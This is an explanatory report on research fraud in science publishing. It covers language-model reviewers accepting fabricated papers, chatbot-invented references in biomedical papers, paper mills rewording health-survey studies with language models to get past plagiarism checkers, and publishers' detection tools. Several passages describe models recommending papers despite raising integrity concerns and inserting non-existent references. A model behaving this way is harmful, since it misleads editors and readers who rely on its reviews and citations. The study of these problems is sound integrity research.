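For every tactic, fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions at the stricter threshold, and those claiming huge improvements did about twice as well. Human reviewers also like impressive results, but an improvement that looks too good should have prompted questions.

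The models often raised integrity concerns about a paper but recommended it anyway. When o3 raised a concern, it gave the paper an acceptable score between 26% and 52% of the time, depending on the tactic. For three of the six sets of papers, o4-mini gave an acceptable score every time it raised a concern.

Jiang and colleagues asked models reviewing 50 fabricated and 50 real papers to look for fabrication as well. The share of papers about which at least one model raised concerns rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures appear to pool the real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been of real papers.

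The best detector was o3, which caught 82% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. If 2% of submissions were fabricated, fewer than one in 25 of its flags would be right. When its only task was detection, it flagged nearly everything, including 84% of the real papers. GPT-4.1 flagged too few papers, catching at most 24% of the fabricated ones.

Current models are much stronger than these three, so the acceptance rates are probably out of date. The reviewers also could not search the literature or run code. A newer model did reject Turner's nonsense paper, but the only flaw in a careful fabrication may be that nobody did the experiments, which even a better reviewer can't discover from the text alone. Human reviewers face the same difficulty, but the study didn't include any for comparison.

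### References to papers that do not exist

A reviewer can check a reference against sources outside the manuscript. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, began counting false references after almost publishing one. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that an AI tool had inserted it while polishing a commentary. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and had checked the list, but missed the false one, which a journal editor caught.

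Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They took 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 from the freely reusable part of PubMed Central, an archive of full biomedical articles. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, these papers had 125.6 million references. The researchers checked only the 97.1 million that had a PMID, the number PubMed gives each article it lists.

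The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. ThePrint reports that their system searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The system also used a language model to exclude real papers whose titles had been shortened or formatted oddly, and people independently checked its results. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so about nine in every 100 references it flagged as fabricated probably were not.

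The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, or 0.36%.

Even in early 2026, more than 99% of papers had no false reference that the audit could detect. A fault in the checker is unlikely to explain the increase, because a constant error rate would have produced a roughly constant number of false alarms. Review articles were about 57% more likely than other papers to contain false references, perhaps because they have longer reference lists and their authors use AI to summarise the literature.

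### Why another audit found far more

The audit probably missed most invented references because it left out the 23% of references without a PMID. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID, so an invented reference will have one only if someone or something attached another article's number.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, examined 111 million references from arXiv, two other preprint servers and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. The team searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to things like websites and news articles and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched for these on Google Scholar.

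Some real references still had no match, because no database is complete. The researchers therefore did not call any single reference fabricated. They measured the share of references that went unmatched before chatbots existed and counted only the increase since then as invented. If 1.0% had been unmatched in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025, for example, they would have estimated that 0.3% of the 2025 references were invented.

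For PubMed Central, the estimate was 0.27% of references in August 2025, or 8,140, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Topaz's figure for early 2026 works out to about 0.015% of the references checked, so the two audits differ by a factor of nearly 20. Zhao and colleagues' method could overestimate the rate if authors had started citing more obscure sources for other reasons. But they also found more false references in fields and papers that showed more signs of AI writing, so the true rate is probably much closer to their figure.

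Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references across all four collections in 2025. They also followed bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained after peer review.

Journals rarely correct such references after publication. At the time of Topaz's audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had no correction or retraction. One paper from November 2025 cites a *Nature* article attributed to a founder of Retraction Watch, who never wrote it. The paper was still unchanged a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

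### What the audits can't tell about causes

The *Lancet* letter lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible sources of false references, but does not specify how much each contributes. Topaz told 林 that the study established that the problem exists but did not establish its cause.

The timing points to language models. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, but authors needed time to adopt the tools, and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Zhao and colleagues found the same turning point and suggest it may also reflect newer tools that search for references and add them automatically. However, Topaz thinks paper mills and changes in how journals review and index papers may have added to the increase.

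A few cases look worse than carelessness. In one 2025 paper on cancer surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the audit checked were false. Within a year, one journal published 11 papers that shared two authors, covered unrelated subjects and contained 15 false references in total. That resembles the output of a paper mill, though the references alone do not prove it.

### How a checker looks up a reference

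Journals can run the same kind of search before publication. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for this. It uses a small language model to split a reference into title, authors, journal and year, then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, and compares the reference with the closest results.

It gives the title, authors and journal similarity scores from 0 to 100, here called *t*, *a* and *j*, and combines them:

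*S* = 0.60 × *t* + 0.25 × *a* + 0.15 × *j*.

A reference with a total of at least 80 counts as verified, one from 60 to 79 as partly matched, and anything lower as probably invented. Suppose a chatbot attaches the wrong authors to a real title and names a journal with a similarity of 20. The total is 60 + 0 + 3 = 63, a partial match. Even with the right journal, the total would be only 75, so a reference with a perfect title can't count as verified if all its authors are wrong.

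The authors' names were the most useful part of a reference for detecting fabrication. Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Many had titles close to those of real papers, but hardly any of the references it labelled as probably invented had the same authors as the closest paper. The tool labelled 66 of the references as probably invented and 28 as partly matched, and it verified the other six. Its sensitivity is 94% if an editor follows up partial matches and 66% if not.

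The higher figure may somewhat overstate the tool's performance. Another company's automatic checker had found the 100 references, so the test left out any realistic enough to fool that checker. Also, if the tool can't find any authors or journal in a reference, it uses the title score in their place, so a reference consisting only of a real paper's title would score 100.

Neralla and colleagues tested no genuine references, so the false positive rate is unknown. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag at least one reference in about a third of honest papers with 40 references. An audit needs a far lower rate, because 0.01% would still produce over 9,700 false alarms in a search of 97.1 million references, more than twice the number of fabrications that Topaz's group reported. Topaz called this the hardest technical problem of the project.

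Real references can fail a database check because the source is a book chapter, a government report or an article in a language that the database covers poorly. Semantic Scholar also limits how often a program can search, and a search that returns nothing gives a genuine paper a score of zero.

Asking a language model whether it recognises the reference is a poor substitute for a search. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested such verifiers on real papers from 2021 to 2023 and on 300 from 2024 and 2025. Most models wrongly flagged far more of the recent papers, and several flagged at least 59% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25%, and only two models had similar rates for both periods. A model can't recognise a paper published after its training data ended, and new manuscripts are most likely to cite recent papers.

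Wrongly flagging a reference as invented does less harm than wrongly flagging text as AI-written, because an author can send a link to the cited paper but can't easily prove they wrote a paragraph unaided.

### When models look things up

Editors may not be able to rely on invented references as evidence for much longer. TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки* describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models hardly ever invent references. A November item in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) had the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". A model can avoid inventing titles by searching a database and copying the record, and a cheat can run the finished list through a free checker before submitting.

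Published papers will take longer to improve because many authors use older or free models, and a paper written today may not appear for half a year. The rate in the *Lancet* audit was still rising in early 2026. Invented references will also remain in papers already published, where investigators can keep looking for them, as they do for tortured phrases.

Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at the *Lancet* journals, says in National Business Daily's *追问“幽灵文献”* (2026) that automatic tools screen every submission but can't always recognise the most realistic false references. Editors there also look up suspicious references themselves, and they reject manuscripts with invented ones, even manuscripts they had initially accepted.

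A lookup can confirm that a reference exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. It would have passed every irrelevant reference in Turner's nonsense paper. To catch them, a person or a model has to open each cited paper and compare it with the claim, which takes much more work and leaves more room for disagreement.

### Careless or dishonest?

A false reference shows that nobody read the cited paper, because it doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that the authors invented their own results. Topaz was an expert on the problem, had checked the list and still missed a false one. False references also appear in editorials, which have no experiments to fabricate. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial, written partly by a journal's own editors, in which at least nine of 31 references didn't exist or had the wrong details.

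The distribution of false references across papers also suggests carelessness. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) had risen 1.43 percentage points since chatbots arrived. The share with at least half unmatched rose only 0.018 points. Most affected authors seem to have accepted a few suggestions from a chatbot without looking them up.

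Suppose that 2% of papers are fabricated, and that 3% of fabricated papers and 0.3% of honest ones contain a false reference. Of 10,000 papers, six fabricated papers and about 29 honest ones would then contain a false reference. About five in six of the papers an editor caught this way would therefore describe research that was really done, and the check would miss 194 of the 200 fabricated papers.

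The number of false references can change that judgment. When only one or two in a long list are false, an editor could reasonably ask the authors to correct them and check the rest. If 18 of 30 are false, the authors can't have based their study on the literature they cite, and the editor should ask to see the original data before considering the paper further.

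## Rewritten studies of public health data

Journals now receive large numbers of short statistical papers based on freely available health surveys, and some of these repeat an analysis from another journal in new words. Asking for the original data does little to expose such papers, because the data are genuine and anyone can download them. Most of the checks described so far also fail, because the patients are real, the averages are possible, and there may be no photographs to examine.

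### One survey, thousands of possible papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government study that uses interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests to assess the health and diet of adults and children. The recruitment target for each two-year round is about 10,000 people, and the 2021–2023 round covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages fetch and analyse them automatically. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, points out that using such a respected source gives a paper instant credibility.

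A typical paper looks for a link between one exposure, such as the level of cadmium in the blood, and one outcome, such as depression. The author runs a regression, which estimates how much more common the outcome is among people with more of the exposure, after allowing for things like age, sex and smoking. If the *p*-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong less than 5% of the time, the author writes up the result. The author can then produce another paper by changing the exposure or the outcome.

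With 700 variables, there are 244,650 possible pairs. If one pair in ten sounded like a plausible topic for a paper, and none of these reflected a real connection, about 1,200 of them would still pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. An author can also test the pairs in men only, in older people only, or over a different set of years.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers, in 147 journals, that linked a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition. An average of four a year came out between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search probably missed many more, because it required papers to have particular words in their titles.

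### What was wrong with them

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a different statistically significant link or a variation on one. A team that tested 28 factors could easily find one or two links by chance. It would normally apply a stricter threshold to allow for this, but no team makes that correction when 28 teams each test one factor.

Suchak and colleagues made it for them, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method. It sorts *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and gives the *i*-th result the limit

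0.05 × *i* ÷ (*m* × *c*), where *c* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.

The method then finds the last result in the list that is within its limit, and keeps that result and everything before it. For 28 results, *c* is about 3.93. The thirteenth result had a *p*-value of 0.002, well within its limit of 0.0059. The next two, at 0.008, were just over their limits, and the other 13 were all between 0.020 and 0.044, above even the highest limit, 0.013. So the method kept 13 of the 28 links.

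Suchak and colleagues concede that the right number of tests is debatable. They counted only published results, which leaves out tests that researchers ran but didn't publish because they found nothing. Including those tests would probably eliminate more of the links.

Many authors also used only part of the data without explaining why. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation and found that only four used every available year. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the necessary data from 1999 to 2020. The reason can be innocent, such as a control variable that some rounds did not measure. But the ten rounds from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 possible periods of consecutive rounds, and an author who tries several has more chances of finding a significant result.

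None of this means that a paper is fabricated. Suchak and colleagues did not claim that any individual paper came from a paper mill, and they consider many of the surviving links scientifically interesting.

### 411 papers on 156 questions

Members of the same group next counted how often authors had published the same analysis twice. For *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues searched PubMed for NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025. After removing comments and papers on a separate Korean survey, they had almost 14,000. They drew up a list of 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, merged different names for the same thing (such as "depressive symptoms" and "depression"), and had a program search the titles for both. This left 3,465 papers.

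The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of papers that shared a pair. They counted papers as redundant if they differed only in minor ways, such as the survey years, the participants' sex or a small shift in age range. A study of a more specific group, such as cancer survivors, did not count as redundant.

They found 411 redundant papers on 156 pairs of exposure and outcome. Most pairs had two papers, but three pairs had six each. One of the three paired the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle, with chronic kidney disease, and its six papers all appeared within a year. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

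The 411 papers appeared in 112 journals, but five journals published 44% of them. In 67 cases a journal published the same pair more than once, including 29 at *Frontiers in Nutrition*. Authors often submitted their papers at about the same time, so an editor could not always have found the earlier one in print.

Repeated papers can make weak evidence look strong, because a reader may count six analyses of one survey as six independent studies. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used simple analyses of NHANES to link low vitamin D to depression. A more careful study of the same survey had found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simple papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful study had two.

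### Copying or coincidence?

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, defines redundant publication as the same authors submitting the same work to several journals, but these rewritten studies usually have different authors. Maupin and colleagues argue that the listed authors may have bought authorship from the same paper mill, and they see no other plausible explanation for the surge as a whole.

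Coincidence could explain more of the redundancy than that. The list of 217 exposures and 162 outcomes allows 35,154 pairs. If each of the 3,465 papers had picked a pair at random, about 325 of them would have shared a pair with another paper. Doubling the number of papers on the same list of questions roughly quadruples the number of coincidences, and the single-factor papers that Suchak and colleagues identified increased almost sixfold between 2022 and 2024. A 17-fold rise in redundant papers could therefore happen without any copying.

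Random choice can't explain the clustering, because it would put three or more papers on only about five pairs, and Maupin and colleagues found 61. Paper mills reusing a template would produce this pattern, but so would honest researchers following a fashion for a new index. Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the manuscripts alone whether the papers came from a mill or from newcomers to a field who did not know about earlier work.

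The timing also does not prove that language models wrote the papers. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by then the yearly count of single-factor papers had jumped from about four to around 30. Ready-made software and templates must have started the rise. Language models may well have accelerated it, but Maupin and colleagues did not test the 411 papers for AI writing.

### Why a plagiarism checker passes a reworded paper

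Maupin and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce such papers without alerting a journal. They picked three heavily duplicated pairs, and three of the researchers each used a different model to turn published papers into a "new" manuscript. They changed the survey years and altered the numbers to fit, so these manuscripts were fabricated. Each manuscript took about two hours to produce, and correcting the models' mistakes typically took another two hours.

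The researchers then submitted the manuscripts to iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many publishers use. Its overall score is the share of the manuscript that matches anything in a large collection of papers and web pages. Each source also gets its own score.

Suppose a manuscript has 4,000 words. If 1,000 of them match one earlier paper, the overall score and that paper's individual score are both 25%, which strongly suggests copying. If 50 papers each match a different 20 words, the overall score is still 25%, but each paper's score is only 0.5%. Those matches are probably stock phrases, such as the standard description of how NHANES recruits people. Springer Nature therefore advises editors to look mainly at the individual scores, and says that scores of 1% to 5% generally don't indicate plagiarism.

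| Exposure and outcome | Model | Overall score | Highest single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-health score and gum disease | GPT-5 | 26% | 5% |
| Body roundness and infertility | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 4% |
| Oxidative balance score and kidney disease | GPT-4o | 14% | 2% |

These scores leave out the reference lists. No source exceeded 5%, so none of the manuscripts would have triggered a warning.

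Rewording works because the checker compares words, and the paper copies an idea. "Higher vitamin D levels were associated with lower odds of depression" and "People with more vitamin D in their blood were less likely to be depressed" report the same finding, but the longest run of words they share is "vitamin D". If a version scored too high, the author could have the model reword it again. Maupin and colleagues' three manuscripts also contained no tortured phrases.

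Three manuscripts are too few to show how often this would succeed. The researchers chose crowded topics, which should have made matches more likely, but they did not run any honest NHANES papers through the checker for comparison. They also do not claim their manuscripts would have got past a careful editor or reviewer.

Matt Spick, who worked on both studies, also edits for the journal *Scientific Reports*. *The next unit of science* (Requarth, 2026) reports that Spick has been receiving one or two nearly identical papers a day to review since at least 2024, all on the same US health dataset and reworded just enough to avoid plagiarism software.

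### Beyond NHANES

A paper mill that uses one open dataset can also use others. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets and compared the counts with those expected from earlier trends.

They made the predictions with a forecasting method called ARIMA, which here works on the yearly change in the number of papers. If *d*ₜ is the change in year *t* and *e*ₜ is the amount by which the forecast for that year was wrong, the model is

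*d*ₜ = *φ* × *d*ₜ₋₁ + *θ* × *e*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ.

The software finds the values of *φ* and *θ* that best fit the past counts. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, and output grew by 100 papers last year, 10 more than forecast, the model predicts growth of 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 83 papers this year. Spick and colleagues fitted the model to the counts from 2014 to 2022, forecast the counts for 2023 to 2025, and flagged a dataset if its 2025 count was above the 95% range of the forecast.

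The researchers excluded five of the 36 datasets because they were too new or had too few papers. Nine of the other 31 exceeded their forecast ranges. If the forecasts were sound, less than one would be expected to do so by chance.

| Dataset | What it holds | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 | Access to individual records or full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health statistics | 17.4× | Open |
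| TriNetX | Hospital records | 8.0× | Institutional licence |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6× | Open |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5× | Application |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2× | Open |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9× | Application |
| NHANES | US health and nutrition survey | 2.4× | Open |
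| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data from British volunteers | 2.3× | Application |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3× | Credentials |

The nine datasets had 23,005 papers in 2025, about half of them (11,577) in excess of the forecast. The paper count for the median dataset grew only 1.2-fold. Papers mentioning "genomics", which the researchers used as a comparison because that field has already tightened its standards, grew 1.4-fold.

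Nine yearly counts are very little data for fitting such a model, so the exact excess is uncertain. Growth can also have legitimate causes. UK Biobank, for example, released new data over the period. But the titles suggest that templates contributed to the growth. The share of CDC WONDER titles containing the word "trends" rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, while no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points in the genomics papers. The evidence from titles is weakest for UK Biobank, where the largest change was about four points.

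Maupin, Suchak and colleagues read a random sample of 40 CDC WONDER papers for *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns* (2026). All 40 used the same statistical method and software, divided the data in the same way and had essentially identical sections on limitations, although their author lists were completely different. These similarities are much stronger evidence of a template than a rising number of papers. No plagiarism checker had stopped the papers.

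### The 30-minute paper

*Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, March 2026) reports a demonstration in which agentic AI, meaning models that carry out a series of tasks by themselves, produced a plausible and entirely new paper in 30 minutes. No person needed to think of the hypothesis or interpret the results. The article gives no error rate, so it is stronger evidence of speed than of quality.

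*Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave several models a simulated dataset and a simple request for a paper on birthweight and adult body mass index. The best paper, by OpenAI's o3, appeared to meet the standard reporting checklist for such studies. The researchers had made the link run in opposite directions in men and women, and o3 noticed this even though they had only asked it to adjust for sex. But the models' papers had incorrect references and left out some results. Much stronger models have come out since o3. Requarth describes a Google system, released in April 2026, that turns a researcher's notes into a manuscript with verified citations in about 40 minutes.

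One person who spends 30 minutes on each paper could produce 16 in a working day, and a journal would have to find reviewers for every one it did not reject without review. Barnett and Spick estimate that mass-produced papers already outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one for some datasets. This is possible for CDC WONDER, since the number of papers per year is 17 times what it was in 2022. It can't be true of NHANES unless most of the papers were already mass-produced before ChatGPT.

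A paper like this is also harder to catch than a reworded one, because a plagiarism checker has no earlier text to match it to.

### Matching papers by research question

Maupin and colleagues found the 411 redundant papers by comparing what the papers were about rather than how they were worded. This method is difficult to evade by rewording because a paper has to name its exposure and outcome for anyone to find and cite it. For example, a paper about kidney disease has to make its subject clear to doctors in the title, however a model words the rest.

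A journal could do the same with each new submission by recording its dataset, exposure, outcome and population, then searching for published papers with the same combination. Maupin and colleagues needed a hand-made list of terms, but a language model could probably extract these details from any abstract. An editor who found five earlier papers could ask the authors what their paper adds. In the 67 cases where a journal published the same pair more than once, searching its own archive and the manuscripts under review would often have been enough to find the overlap.

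Nobody has measured how accurate such a screen would be. The researchers read titles and abstracts, not full papers, and had no independent list of true duplicates to test their method against. A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Each of the 156 pairs had a first paper, so at most 255 of the 411 papers repeated something already published.

When several versions are under review at once, none of them will be in a public database. Maupin and colleagues therefore suggest that publishers share a register of submissions. Each publisher would have to tell its competitors, at least in coded form, what its authors are working on.

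Mills could avoid a match by changing the question slightly. Adding "in cancer survivors" to the title would have been enough to keep a paper out of Maupin and colleagues' count. Several body measurements are so similar that a mill could swap one for another and get nearly the same result. Even more simply, a mill could choose a new pair, since most of the 35,154 pairs are still unused. Matching by question can stop the sixth paper on kidney disease, but not papers produced in 30 minutes on new questions.

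Because the data are public, anyone can also check a paper by downloading the same survey years and repeating the analysis. The three manuscripts with altered numbers would probably have failed this check. Language models can now do most of the reanalysis, so an editor could feasibly check every such submission this way. But the check only catches paper mills that invent their results, and they have little reason to do so now that running the real analysis is so easy.

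### Rejecting the whole category

Some publishers have started to automatically reject papers on large open datasets. This rule is attractive because it takes almost no effort to apply and doesn't depend on detecting anything. Suchak and colleagues favour a more selective version, in which editors treat a single-factor study of a complex disease as a warning sign. They also offer a standard paragraph that reviewers can use to recommend rejection, which explains that such studies have become very easy to produce and add little.

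A blanket ban has a very high false positive rate. Across the nine datasets, the earlier trend accounts for about half of the papers published in 2025. If those were all sound and the rest were all worthless, a ban would reject one good paper for every bad one. It would also block corrections. The study that explained away the link between vitamin D and depression used NHANES data, so a journal with a ban would have rejected it along with the three papers it contradicts.

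Among honest authors, bans on papers that use public health data probably do the most harm to those with the least money, because many of them can get only free data. Some journals have tried to avoid this. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025) sets conditions for such papers instead of excluding them. This checklist is fairer than a ban, but a language model can also produce a paper that meets its conditions.

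Bans may also move the problem elsewhere. In their study of CDC WONDER, Maupin and colleagues suggest that restrictions at the publishers PLOS and Frontiers pressured mills to find other datasets, which may partly explain the rapid growth in 2025. The evidence for this is thin. Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that anyone was abandoning one dataset for another, and the CDC WONDER papers came largely from authors in different countries, so they may have had different producers. In any case, a ban at one publisher leaves a mill free to send the same manuscript to another.

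### Registering a plan before seeing the data

Barnett and Spick call these bans a second-best solution. They would prefer to control the data, for example by requiring researchers to register a protocol publicly before they get access. Spick and colleagues also recommend controlled access with compulsory registration.

Under such a system, a researcher would publish a dated plan naming the exposure, the outcome, the survey years and the statistical method. The data provider would then release the data and issue a reference number, which the researcher would have to print in the paper. An editor could use the number to check that the paper matched the plan.

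This would deal with several of the faults that Suchak and colleagues found. An author could no longer try 55 periods and report the best one without departing from the plan. Readers could count the plans that never led to a paper and so estimate much better how many tests lay behind each significant result. The register would also list every research question before anyone wrote about it, so duplicates would show up months earlier.

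NHANES data are already public, and people around the world have copies of the files from past rounds. They can run an analysis first, see which results are significant and then register a plan to look for them. Registration could therefore work properly only for data that the provider has not yet released, and even then an approved user could pass a copy to others.

Controlling access does not always slow production either. The table of fast-growing datasets includes several that require an application, credentials or a licence. UK Biobank and FinnGen are weaker examples, because most of the formulaic papers on them use summary genetic results that are open to everyone. TriNetX is a clearer case. Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026) counts more than 4,400 articles that mention it. It reports that most of the studies its authors see rely on the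 company's online dashboard, which does the analysis without showing researchers individual patient records. A licence that comes with a tool for producing results in minutes restricts who can mass-produce papers but not how many they produce.

Barnett and Spick predict that fraudsters will most likely respond by registering thousands of plans. If a mill registers 5,000 and none of the links is real, it will still get about 250 significant results by chance, each with a genuine plan that predates the analysis. The register would at least expose the mass registration if the provider required real names and somebody checked. Limiting the number of plans per person would also help, though a mill with many customers could register a few in each customer's name.

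Honest researchers would bear most of the burden of registration. If preparing a protocol and waiting for approval added one working day per paper, the 5,182 NHANES papers of 2024 would have taken more than 20 extra working years in total. A paper mill could have a language model write each protocol in minutes. Registration also suits research with a clear hypothesis better than open-ended exploration, which is a legitimate use of a large survey as long as authors describe it honestly.

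Spick and colleagues also mention a more radical option, in which journals would treat any simple link between one exposure and one outcome in an open dataset as already available to everyone, and therefore not worth a paper. A single team could test all the plausible pairs once, correct for the number of tests and put the results in a searchable table. Researchers could still publish work that explained one of the links or tested it in other data. Editors would reject papers that only reported a simple link, so they would no longer need to decide whether a paper mill, a newcomer or a language model had written them.

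## Checks on authors and records, and proposals to change rewards

Every manuscript includes information about its authors, such as their names, employers, funders and earlier papers. Publishers and independent investigators compare this information across many papers to find patterns that an editor could not see in a single manuscript. Others propose changing what employers and funders reward.

### How publishers share warnings

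STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, launched the STM Integrity Hub in May 2022. According to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), Elsevier and Springer Nature donated detection software they had written for their own journals. Outside companies supply other tools. Competition law limits how closely rival publishers can coordinate, so each decides for itself what to do about a warning.

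One of the Hub's tools looks for manuscripts sent to several journals at once. Most publishers forbid this, but it can save months for a paper mill that has promised its customers publication. Editors would rarely notice on their own because journals keep submissions confidential. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026) cites an estimate that half of all duplicate submissions come from paper mills.

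Rockefeller University Press' staff guide, *Duplicate submissions*, explains how the check works. When an author submits a manuscript, the journal's software automatically sends the manuscript's details to the Hub, which compares them with every manuscript under consideration at a participating publisher. If two match, both publishers get an email showing how closely the abstracts and author lists agree. Rockefeller then puts its manuscript on hold and investigates. Its staff can confirm the match, and the other publisher sees the confirmation. They can also mark the manuscript as a suspected mill product, but the other publisher doesn't see that label.

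The Hub keeps a manuscript in this check only until the journal accepts or rejects it or the author withdraws it. This is fair to honest authors, who may send a rejected paper elsewhere. But a mill can avoid the check by submitting to one journal at a time. It could also have a language model reword the manuscript for each journal, and there seem to be no published tests of how much rewording a manuscript can have before the check misses it.

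### What the interception figures count

In January 2026, publishers said that the Hub was intercepting about 1,000 mill submissions a month out of 125,000 screened. In June, STM (2026) reported 200,000 manuscripts screened a month and 20 tools, up from 15, but still about 1,000 interceptions. The interception figure may be out of date, because the June sheet credits data that publishers supplied in September 2025. If it is current, the share of submissions intercepted has fallen from 0.8% to 0.5%.

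The research integrity unit at Frontiers, an open-access publisher in Switzerland, has 66 people and rejects around 40,000 manuscripts a year, according to the research magazine Horizons. That is about 3,300 a month, more than three times the figure for the whole Hub, even though Frontiers is only one publisher.

| Who reports it | What it counts | Number | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
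| STM, from its members' data | Submissions intercepted as suspected mill products | About 1,000 a month | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| Zimmer and Bousquet, for their own journal | Submissions rejected at once over ethical concerns | About 50 to 75 a year | 10% to 15% |
| Frontiers, in Horizons | All rejections by its integrity unit | About 40,000 a year | More than 25% |

The Frontiers figure covers more than suspected mill papers. It presumably includes plagiarism, missing ethical approval and many of the formulaic studies of open health data that Frontiers now restricts. STM's figure is narrower, but it counts suspected manuscripts, some of which may be honest. It may also be a small part of all the mill papers submitted. If 2% of submissions come from mills, about 4,000 of the 200,000 manuscripts screened each month are mill papers, and the Hub intercepts at most a quarter of them.

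### Why the signals stay secret

Publishers check for plagiarism, odd paraphrases, manipulated images, off-topic references and text written by language models, but they don't publish the details. They told Horizons that this is "so as not to inform bad actors". Scancar and colleagues gave much the same reason for not releasing their classifier.

Secrecy also makes a warning harder to use. Zimmer and Bousquet, the current and former editors-in-chief of a pharmacology journal, explain that software may label an article as high risk without giving the editor much information to judge the alert. The editor can't weigh the warning properly without knowing what triggered it, because a figure copied from another paper is strong evidence and a free email address is very weak evidence.

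As with that classifier, outsiders can't measure the error rate, and STM's report lists false positives as a problem that still needs work. Publishers could allow outside tests without revealing their signals. An independent body could collect 1,000 manuscripts whose laboratory records it had checked, run them through the tools and publish only the number flagged. If the tools flagged none, the false positive rate on such papers would very probably be below 0.3%. The same body could also run papers known to come from paper mills to measure what share the tools catch.

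Some researchers want detection to be independent of publishers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues argue in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025) that separate bodies should handle detection, investigation and punishment, and that none should have a conflict of interest. The Stockholm Declaration, a set of proposals for reforming scientific publishing, calls for detection by researcher-controlled bodies that publishers don't fund, according to *Is the paper you're reading even real?* (2026). Anna Abalkina, who studies academic corruption at the Free University of Berlin, told Horizons that commercial publishers have little incentive to really fight paper mills. Many journals charge authors a fee for each paper they publish, so rejecting a paper costs them money.

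### How network analysis works

Network analysis looks for groups of people whose publishing records fit together strangely. An investigator represents each author as a point and draws a line between two authors who have written a paper together. One useful measure is the clustering coefficient, which shows how many of an author's co-authors have also worked with one another. If an author has *k* co-authors, and *L* pairs of them have shared a paper, then

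*C* = *L* ÷ (*k* × (*k* − 1) ÷ 2).

Suppose a broker appears on ten papers and sells four places on each, to 40 different people in all. These buyers form 780 possible pairs, but only the six pairs on each paper have published together, so *L* is 60 and *C* is about 0.08. The head of a laboratory might write ten papers with the same eight colleagues, who form 28 possible pairs. If 25 of those pairs have shared a paper, *C* is about 0.89.

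An honest statistician who helps many separate research teams would also have a low value, so investigators look for further signs, such as co-authors from unrelated fields, people whose affiliations change from one paper to the next, and groups of papers that cite each other unusually often.

### The Pharmakon network

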